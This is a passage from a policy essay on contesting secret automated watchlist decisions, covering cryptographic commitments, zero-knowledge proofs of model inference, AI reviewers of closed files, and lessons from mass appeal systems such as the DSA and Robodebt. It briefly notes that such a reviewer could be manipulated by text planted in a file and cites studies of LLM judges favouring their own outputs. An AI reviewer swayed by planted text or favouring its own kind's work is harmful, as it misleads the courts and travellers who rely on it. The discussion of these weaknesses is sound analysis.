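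Those experts assist the judge. A technical advocate would work for the traveller and look for anything that helped him, like the licensed representatives Stewart proposed for test queries. The source code would not be enough. In machine learning, as Kroll and colleagues explain, the code shows how a system learns from data but not the rule it has learned. The advocate would also need:

| Access | Mistakes it could expose |
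|---|---|
| Every input the model received, and where it came from | Another person's records, or one rumour that entered the file three times |
| The exact version of the model and its random settings | A result that changes when someone runs the model again |
| The cut-off score, with the date of each change | A cut-off that officials lowered just before they flagged him |
| Logs of the human review | An approval after ten seconds, or a file that nobody opened |
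| Error rates for similar people | A flag that is usually wrong about people like him |

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show how likely a flagged person is to be dangerous. Suppose the model screens 10,000 people who travel much as he does, and five of them are dangerous. It flags four of the five, along with 100 harmless people. The agency can truthfully say that the model is right about 99 per cent of travellers, yet only 4 of the 104 people it flags, or one in 26, are dangerous. A judge deciding how much weight to give the flag needs the second figure. The agency may not have that figure, because nobody knows which of the people it left alone were dangerous, or how many of those it stopped were harmless.

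A technical advocate would face most of the same problems as a special advocate. The advocate might find that one flight added 30 points to the score, but could not ask the traveller whether he took it. The agency would decide who got a clearance, provide the room and the computer, and keep the logs. British special advocates have long complained that they have no practical way to call their own witnesses, and a technical advocate who doubted a hospital record would need someone to contact the hospital.

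It may also be hard to find an independent expert, because many of the people who have both a clearance and the right skills work for the agencies or their contractors.

### Checks inside the government

The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that making officials explain classified decisions to others in government can improve those decisions and discourage abuse, even if no outsider reads the explanation. Deeks was a deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022.

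Her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* applies similar concerns to AI. One box is the secrecy around national security work, and the other, inside it, is a system that even its users may not understand. Patel's (2025) review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, describes the book's argument that the usual overseers will struggle. Government lawyers, for example, will find it hard to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. An outside advocate would presumably find it even harder.

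Deeks mainly wants Congress to regulate high-risk systems by statute and receive reports on them. She also suggests an expert board like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can read classified information. Patel considers this kind of oversight critical but thinks the existing board would need a much wider mission and more resources. The board is also politically vulnerable. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. One of them was Edward Felten, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms*.

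Deeks also expects the surveillance court to ask what data a model was trained on and how often it is wrong. Patel is less sure the court would ask, and suggests that Congress require the government to include this information in its applications.

These proposals would help the public more than they would help a particular traveller, who could not make Congress or a board open his file. Written reasons would probably help him most. If an official had to record at the time why a score of 110 justified a listing, a technical advocate could later test those reasons. The advocate would still need to know that nobody had rewritten the reasons or replaced the model after the traveller complained.

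### Sealing the rule in advance

A cryptographic commitment deals with that worry. It is a short published code computed from the hidden file and a secret key. The code does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file and the key can confirm that they match the code, so a change to the file would be detected. Without the key, outsiders could identify a file that is easy to guess. If a file contained only a score from 0 to 200, for example, they could compute the code for all 201 possibilities and see which one matched.

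Kroll and colleagues combine three commitments with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Their scheme could work like this for a traveller:

1. On 1 March the agency publishes commitment A, which fixes its model and a cut-off score of 100.
2. On 10 June the model assesses the traveller. The agency publishes commitment B to his inputs and commitment C to the result, a score of 110.
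3. The agency produces a proof that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the result in C.
4. The traveller's lawyer runs a program that checks the proof against the three published codes, without seeing the model, the inputs or the score.
5. If he sues, the judge can order the agency to open all three commitments in private and confirm that the contents have not changed.

The agency could no longer lower the cut-off after learning who he was, add a report to his file after he complained, or invent a score for someone an official disliked. If everyone's proof refers to the same commitment A, he also knows that officials did not write a special rule for him. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for government records, in which the public could audit secret data under secret rules and officials could not back-date an entry.

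Commitments are useful without the proof, but an agency could still cheat by committing to a meaningless file or failing to produce the key when a judge asked for it. Kroll and colleagues note that a court would then know something was wrong but not what, and could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The proof prevents this by showing from the start that the sealed files contain a working rule and real inputs to it.

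Because commitment C can stay sealed, an agency could give everyone who complains a valid proof without confirming or denying that it had flagged anyone. Halil Demir would then know that an automated assessment of him had followed a fixed rule, but not its result.

The scheme suits a lottery better than a decision to put someone on a watchlist. The US Diversity Visa Lottery offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year, and some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people. Kroll and colleagues found that its software drew random numbers in a way nobody could reproduce. They suggest calculating each draw from a number the applicant chooses, a number the State Department committed to beforehand, and an identifier neither side can change, so that nobody can manipulate the result. Applicants could then check that the draw was fair, which is the only thing most of them dispute.

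TSA could use the same method to prove to passengers that it had picked them for extra screening at random. But a passenger on the Selectee List would soon notice that his searches came without a proof. To keep the list secret, TSA would have to refuse proofs to everyone.

### Checking a sum without seeing the numbers

It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without seeing what went into it. A common method, called sumcheck, relies on the fact that two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose a score is the sum of four secret numbers, 40, 20, 30 and 20, and the agency says that the total is 110:

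1. The agency commits to the formula *h*(*x*, *y*) = 40 − 20*x* − 10*y* + 10*xy*, which gives back the four numbers when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1.
2. It adds *h*(*x*, 0) and *h*(*x*, 1) and sends the checker the result, 70 − 30*x*. This equals 70 when *x* is 0 and 40 when *x* is 1, and the checker confirms that these add up to 110.
3. The checker picks a random *x*, say 2, which makes the line equal 10.
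4. The agency sends *h*(2, *y*), which is 10*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, as they should.
5. The checker picks a random *y*, say 3, and the agency opens its commitment at that single point to show that *h*(2, 3) really is 30.

If the agency claimed a total of 120, it would have to send a false line in the second step. That line would match the true one at no more than one value of *x*, so the checker's random choice would almost certainly be a different value. The agency would then have to lie again, and the final check would expose the lie. Real systems choose from so many values that the chance of a lie going undetected is negligible. The method is also quick for the checker, because a sum of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds.

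This simple version leaks a little, because the checker learns that two of the numbers add up to 70. A zero-knowledge version uses random numbers to hide such details. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how researchers extend the idea to whole AI models by chaining these checks from layer to layer and using tables of permitted values for operations that are not sums.

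### How long the proofs take

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a system that handles many kinds of model on a single server. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapts the very large model DeepSeek-V3 but times only parts of it. By November 2026 the results were much better. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast new system and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

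In the table, parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, most of them called weights, and tokens are words or parts of words.

| Reported by | System and model size | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | ZKTorch, 7 billion | 2,645 seconds for one token | Yes |
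| Wang | ZK-DeepSeek, 671 billion | 204,138 seconds (57 hours) for one matrix multiplication | Yes |
| Solberg | FlashProve, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Solberg | Sable, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

The one-token run makes progress look faster than it has been, because a long proof spreads its fixed overhead over many tokens. A fairer comparison is with zkLLM, from 2024. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

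Proofs also now take less time relative to running the model. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system that took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That was about 1,560 times as long as computing them. Dividing the proof into parts made proving up to 6.84 times faster. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation.

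Of the two newest systems, Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. The other, FlashProve, hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of output. That might be enough for a model that answers "flag" or "clear", but not for one that writes a report.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated these proofs as still requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. It objected to their cost, which already looks like a less serious problem. A proof from Sable for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, and an agency could commit to every decision but prove only those that someone challenges. TSA took eleven weeks to answer Saad bin Khalid's lawyer, so a proof that ran overnight would have added little to his wait.

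But the agency would have to plan ahead. AI models normally use approximate arithmetic, and their results can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer is processing together. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so the agency would have to convert its model before using it to make decisions. Sable's conversion of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time, and conversions of two others scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. However, a proof about a converted model does not show what the original would have decided about a particular person.

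A court that can appoint a cleared expert may not need a proof, because the expert can open the commitments and run the model again. Commitments take very little computation and would provide much of the benefit. The proof matters most to people who will never get a clearance, including the traveller.

### A valid proof of a wrong decision

In Rahinah Ibrahim's case, an FBI agent filled in a form backwards. If software had processed that form, a zero-knowledge proof would have correctly shown that she belonged on the No Fly List under the form's rules.

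A proof shows that the agency applied the committed rule to the committed inputs, but not that the inputs were true and complete or that the rule was fair. A proof based on an informant's lie is still valid. Kroll and colleagues call this guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that officials applied announced rules consistently, and they accept that consistently applied rules may still be bad policy.

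Proofs can test for some precisely defined kinds of fairness. An agency could prove that a traveller's score would have been the same if he were a woman, or that the model never used his religion as an input. But, as with test queries, the model could still use his name as a proxy for his religion, and the agency would have no reason to volunteer a proof of whether it did.

Judges may also read too much into the mathematics. A judge who hears that an agency has "proved" its decision correct may be less likely to ask where the informant's report came from.

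### An AI system that reads the file

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose using a capable AI model as a trusted go-between for parties who will not show each other their data. Strict controls would limit the model's inputs and outputs, and it would keep no memory afterwards. In a secret-evidence case, a second AI system of this kind could read the closed material and the traveller's reply, then choose one of a few fixed answers, such as "the reply contradicts a key fact".

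An answer chosen from a list of four reveals at most two bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The court would have to fix the question in advance, because even one bit can reveal the whole secret if the question is "Is my mother the informant?"

A model could also act as an advocate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The human judges could read only short quotations from the story, which a program had checked. They chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. This is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment could treat the story as true, whereas a traveller's advocate needs to notice when the file is false.

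The practical case for such systems is strong. Britain has few special advocates, and many of them stopped taking new cases over pay and support. A model could read the file of everyone who complains. Deleting a copy of the model also removes what it has read, whereas a lawyer's memory of a file can't be erased.

Using two copies of an AI model could ease the worst restriction on special advocates, who normally cannot question the traveller they act for once they have read the closed file. One copy, which never sees the file, could interview the traveller for days about the past twenty years. The second could compare the transcript with the file and send nothing back to him. The first copy could ask about all 1,040 weeks, so its questions would not reveal that only one week in March 2011, say, mattered. Few people could answer most of these questions from memory, but old messages and receipts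 might help.

### Who checks the checker?

The second system may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in one set of tests. A reviewer that catches most errors could therefore miss many of the ones that matter here, which are those a similar model has already made.

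An AI reviewer may also prefer the first system's work to the traveller's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to score their own summaries of news articles above other summaries that people considered equally good. Judging a legal file is a different task, but a reviewer from the same model family as the system that wrote an assessment might well find that assessment more convincing than the traveller's reply. Using a model from another developer should help, though models from different developers also share errors.

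The agency would probably run the reviewer on its own computers, since the file could not leave the building, and might also write the reviewer's instructions. An instruction to "decide whether this listing is reasonable" would likely produce a very different report from one to "find every reason why this listing could be wrong". The instructions need not contain secrets, so the agency could publish them, along with a commitment to the model version. It would also have to guard against text in the file or the traveller's reply that was written to manipulate the reviewer.

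A judge could question the reviewer, change its instructions and run it again, but the traveller could not. The reviewer's explanation might not describe what actually produced its answer. Like the special advocate, the reviewer would also not know anything that was in neither the file nor the interview. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help it discover the informant's grudge if nobody had mentioned it.

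Testing could show how serious these problems are. The Lawfare article recommends using realistic cases to test any procedure for contesting decisions before an agency relies on it. Testers could plant false reports in old files and compare how many the reviewer and human advocates each find. Famous errors such as Ibrahim's would be poor tests because they may be in a model's training data.

Lui explains that critics of closed hearings think people should be heard partly out of respect for them as "beings capable of explaining themselves". On this view, excluding them is wrong even if the decision is right. An AI reviewer would not answer this objection even if it did very well. But a traveller who had to choose might reasonably prefer an AI reviewer that found the mistake to a lawyer who missed it.

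## Are individual appeals enough when a system judges millions?

An AI reviewer could read the file of everyone who complains, but most people a system wrongly flags will probably never complain. How much this matters depends on a few numbers that security agencies seldom publish, so the first example below uses invented ones.

### Ten million people and 500 successful appeals

Suppose a system screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real threats. It catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a tenth of the innocent people appeal and half of those succeed, the agency clears about 500 and leaves about 9,500 innocent people flagged.

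In general, the number of innocent people still flagged after appeals is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

where *N* is the number of innocent people screened, *f* the share of them the system flags, *a* the share of those who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| What changes | Innocent people flagged | Cleared on appeal | Still flagged |
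|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| The system catches every threat | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| There are 1,000 threats instead of 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Twice as many innocent people appeal | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| All their appeals succeed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| The system wrongly flags half as many | 5,000 | 250 | 4,750 |
| It wrongly flags a tenth as many | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

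The rate of wrongful flags matters most by far. Even if all 10,000 innocent people appealed and half of them won, 5,000 would still be flagged. Halving the rate and leaving appeals as they were would leave slightly fewer innocent people flagged. If there were more real threats, a larger share of flags would be right, about 8 per cent, but no fewer innocent people would be flagged.

An agency can lower the rate by raising the cut-off score, but it will then miss some threats. Better data would avoid that trade-off, if the agency can get them.

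The appeal rate for a secret system may also be lower than one in ten, because people who don't know that it has flagged them can't appeal.

### What happened when Europe gave everyone an appeal

The largest real test of mass appeals is on social media. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to give reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" when they remove something, and to say whether they used automated tools. Platforms don't have to reveal how those tools detect a violation so, as Stewart points out, users can't check what triggered a removal or whether different wording would have avoided it. People barred from flying face a similar problem, though their loss is much more serious than losing a video. Social media users can complain to the platform, and then go to an independent dispute body or a court.

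Users have exercised the first of these rights widely. Over about two years, they appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms and won 30 per cent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result, according to Maynard's tally of their filings in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. TikTok reversed 46.2 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent. The figures don't show whether YouTube makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints or is slower to admit its errors.

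Most decisions still go unchallenged. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative in that half-year, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). It received 15.4 million complaints, about six per hundred actions. This is only a rough appeal rate, because some complaints concern earlier decisions or posts that TikTok refused to remove. Trujillo and colleagues also found only 169 million of these actions in the public database that is supposed to record them.

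Like watchlist complaints, these appeals are a poor guide to how many mistakes a system makes, but they can set a minimum. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three people at Meta, reasons that a platform concedes a mistake when it reverses a removal based on the original evidence. However few people appeal, the system has made at least as many mistakes as the platform has conceded this way, excluding any reversals it granted out of goodwill or in error.

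TikTok's figures show the promise of this check and its main difficulty. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions, or 2.8 per cent of its 258.7 million actions. It also reported that 97.6 per cent of its automated removals were correct, implying that 2.4 per cent were wrong. TikTok therefore seems to have conceded more mistakes than it estimated it had made in total. The estimate could still be right, because the two figures may cover different decisions, and Agarwal and colleagues advise suspecting such a mismatch first. To find out, TikTok would have to trace each reversal to a decision in the group it used for its estimate.

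### Winning by default

Very few users go on to take their dispute to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the disputes they decided.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72 per cent of them the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the overall rate of user wins probably makes the platforms look worse than they are. When the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but had the material to review fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about a third of those.

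In principle this is the *Kadi II* rule that an authority can't rely on evidence it won't produce. But the Court of Justice could annul Kadi's listing, whereas the dispute bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms, so a platform that loses by default faces little consequence beyond the fee. One of these bodies, User Rights, has tracked what platforms do after its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work at User Rights, reports that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms.

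### Benefits that few people fight for

Appeals are also rare when the stakes are higher. Many older Americans get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private insurers that require advance approval for some treatments. KFF, a health research organisation, found that these insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals and at least partly won 81.7 per cent of those appeals.

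These rates are better than the invented ones, but appeals still changed fewer than one refusal in ten. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82 per cent rate at which refusals were overturned on appeal may not apply to the unchallenged ones. But some of those may still have been wrong, since Michigan reversed tens of thousands of MiDAS fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

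### Robodebt

Australia's government had plenty of warning from individual cases. From 2015 to 2019 it ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Officials took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's fortnights, much as MiDAS averaged quarterly earnings. They then raised a debt against anyone who appeared to have earned too much and couldn't show otherwise.

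In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for that person, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. Carney reached the same conclusion in later cases. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them. An appeal would have gone to a level that did publish its rulings, so the department avoided a public defeat by accepting each loss.

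Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. Officials then recalculated it as zero, which left the judge nothing to decide, much as taking Yonas Fikre off the No Fly List nearly ended his lawsuit. Deanna Amato's case lasted longer, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. In 2021, the judge who approved a class settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

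A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It recommended that the department identify tribunal rulings with wider legal consequences and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that important first-level rulings be public. These modest changes might have ended the scheme more than two years earlier, because the people who appealed had already found the fault, but the department treated each ruling as if it concerned only one person.

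### One successful appeal, thousands of corrections

Meta made a smaller version of the same mistake. It keeps banks of forbidden images and automatically removes copies of them. Someone wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia, and the software began deleting it wherever it appeared. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review such cases, reported in its *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022) that 215 users had appealed and 210 had won. Meta restored their posts but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software could keep deleting it. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank and reversed all the other removals only after the Board took up the case.

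The Oversight Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals automatically trigger a review of the banked image. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, listed this recommendation as "implementing in part".

An agency could build the same principle into any system that keeps proper logs:

1. The reviewer who allows an appeal records whether the mistake was peculiar to one person, such as a missed alibi, or could affect others, such as a bad rule or data source.
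2. If it could affect others, the agency stops relying on the rule or source and finds every decision that used it.
3. It runs those cases again without the fault and reverses any that no longer reach the cut-off.
4. It tells the people affected, including those who never appealed.

This makes a low appeal rate much less damaging. In the invented example, each innocent person has a 5 per cent chance of appealing and winning. If a bad rule flags 100 innocent people, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If it flags only 20, the chance is 64 per cent. These figures assume the appeals are independent, which they won't quite be. If one bad rule caused 6,000 of the 10,000 wrongful flags, a single successful appeal could clear all 6,000, twelve times as many as all the individual appeals would.

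It also suits secret systems, because the agency can do all of this without revealing the rule. The weak point is the first step, because an agency that faces thousands of refunds has a strong reason to describe every mistake as a one-off. Somebody outside the agency should be able to check that description. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their results and the rule changes that followed. For a secret system, the register might have to give only totals, but even "210 successful appeals, no change to the rule" would have alerted someone to the cartoon.

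A bad rule may be hard to isolate if a model adds up 2,000 small inputs, but the agency can still correct the model and rerun it on everyone.

### Looking for mistakes nobody has reported

Reopening similar cases still depends on someone appealing and winning. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that appeals were a poor way to make welfare decisions accurate, and that agencies should borrow quality control from industry. Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) similarly argues that regulators of online platforms concentrate too much on individual posts and too little on how companies design and run the whole system.

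The most useful of these system-wide duties is probably random re-examination. Reviewers decide a random sample of cases afresh, whether or not anyone has complained. If they recheck 400 fraud findings and 30 per cent turn out to be wrong, the true share is probably between 25 and 35 per cent. That holds whether the agency made 10,000 findings or 10 million, so a large system doesn't need a larger sample. Random re-examination is much worse at finding missed threats. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 people whom the system did not flag would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of the ten missed threats.

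Random checks can also achieve very little. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its draft decisions for quality review. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus, which followed those cases through later appeals and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often courts sent them back. The study's explanation was that the Board wanted to report high accuracy, which is harder when reviewers find many errors. Random checks therefore work best if the reviewers don't answer to whoever made the decisions.

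Publishing error rates would help outsiders only if the agency chose the right ones. Trujillo and colleagues report that Facebook listed its automated moderation as 100 per cent accurate while acknowledging that it caught only 52 per cent of what it should have. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish accuracy figures but doesn't define accuracy or require a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that users fail to overturn, and then improve its score by rejecting more appeals.

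A third duty is to make judgments expire unless someone renews them. British control orders expired after a year unless the Home Secretary renewed them. On the US watchlist, by contrast, a name stays until somebody decides to remove it, even with the twice-yearly reviews. Expiry eventually clears forgotten mistakes, but it also clears correct judgments about real threats if officials fall behind on renewals. Renewal does no good if an official runs the same model on the same data, so the rule would need to require a fresh look at the evidence.

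### What an audit can't know

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend individual appeals in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They support system-wide regulation but deny that it can replace a person's right to challenge a decision. They argue that appeals improve accuracy, because the person often has information that the decision-maker lacks. They also argue that people are entitled to take part in serious decisions about themselves and to have someone answer them.

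The first reason shows a gap in random re-examination. Reviewers who only reread the files would miss an informant's convincing lie, just as a judge would, so 400 files built on such lies would appear to have a very low error rate.

An appeal helps only if people can supply what they know. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain their disagreement or submit evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

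The second reason would apply even to a very accurate system. Abiri argues that people judge power partly by whether they can question it and get a credible second look, so good performance alone won't make them accept it. An audit can't give them that chance. Stewart gives the example of a job applicant who learns that a hiring system has a "3% disparate impact" on some group. The figure is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't tell her whether the system treated *her* unfairly.

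Defenders of audits reasonably answer that an appeal does nothing for the 9,500 people who don't bring one, and who may also have the least time, money or confidence. Stewart cites the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's argument that individual remedies can't address structural harms, and agrees that individual remedies should complement wider reforms. It seems wrong to make people choose between appeals and audits. Appeals are good for discovering facts and audits for measuring how common a mistake is, and a duty to reopen similar cases lets each benefit from the other.

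Auditors can also collect some of the missing facts by contacting the people whose cases they sample. Since 2001, the US Labor Department has run a programme that checks samples of refused unemployment claims, and its investigators can ask the claimant and the employer what happened. Watchlist auditors can't call only listed travellers, because a call would then reveal the listing. But they could interview a random sample of everyone who complains to DHS TRIP. Very few of these people are on the list, so an invitation would reveal almost nothing, and the auditors could compare the listed people's answers with their files. To include even ten of the roughly 180 US persons who complained and stayed on the list, they would need to interview more than a thousand people.
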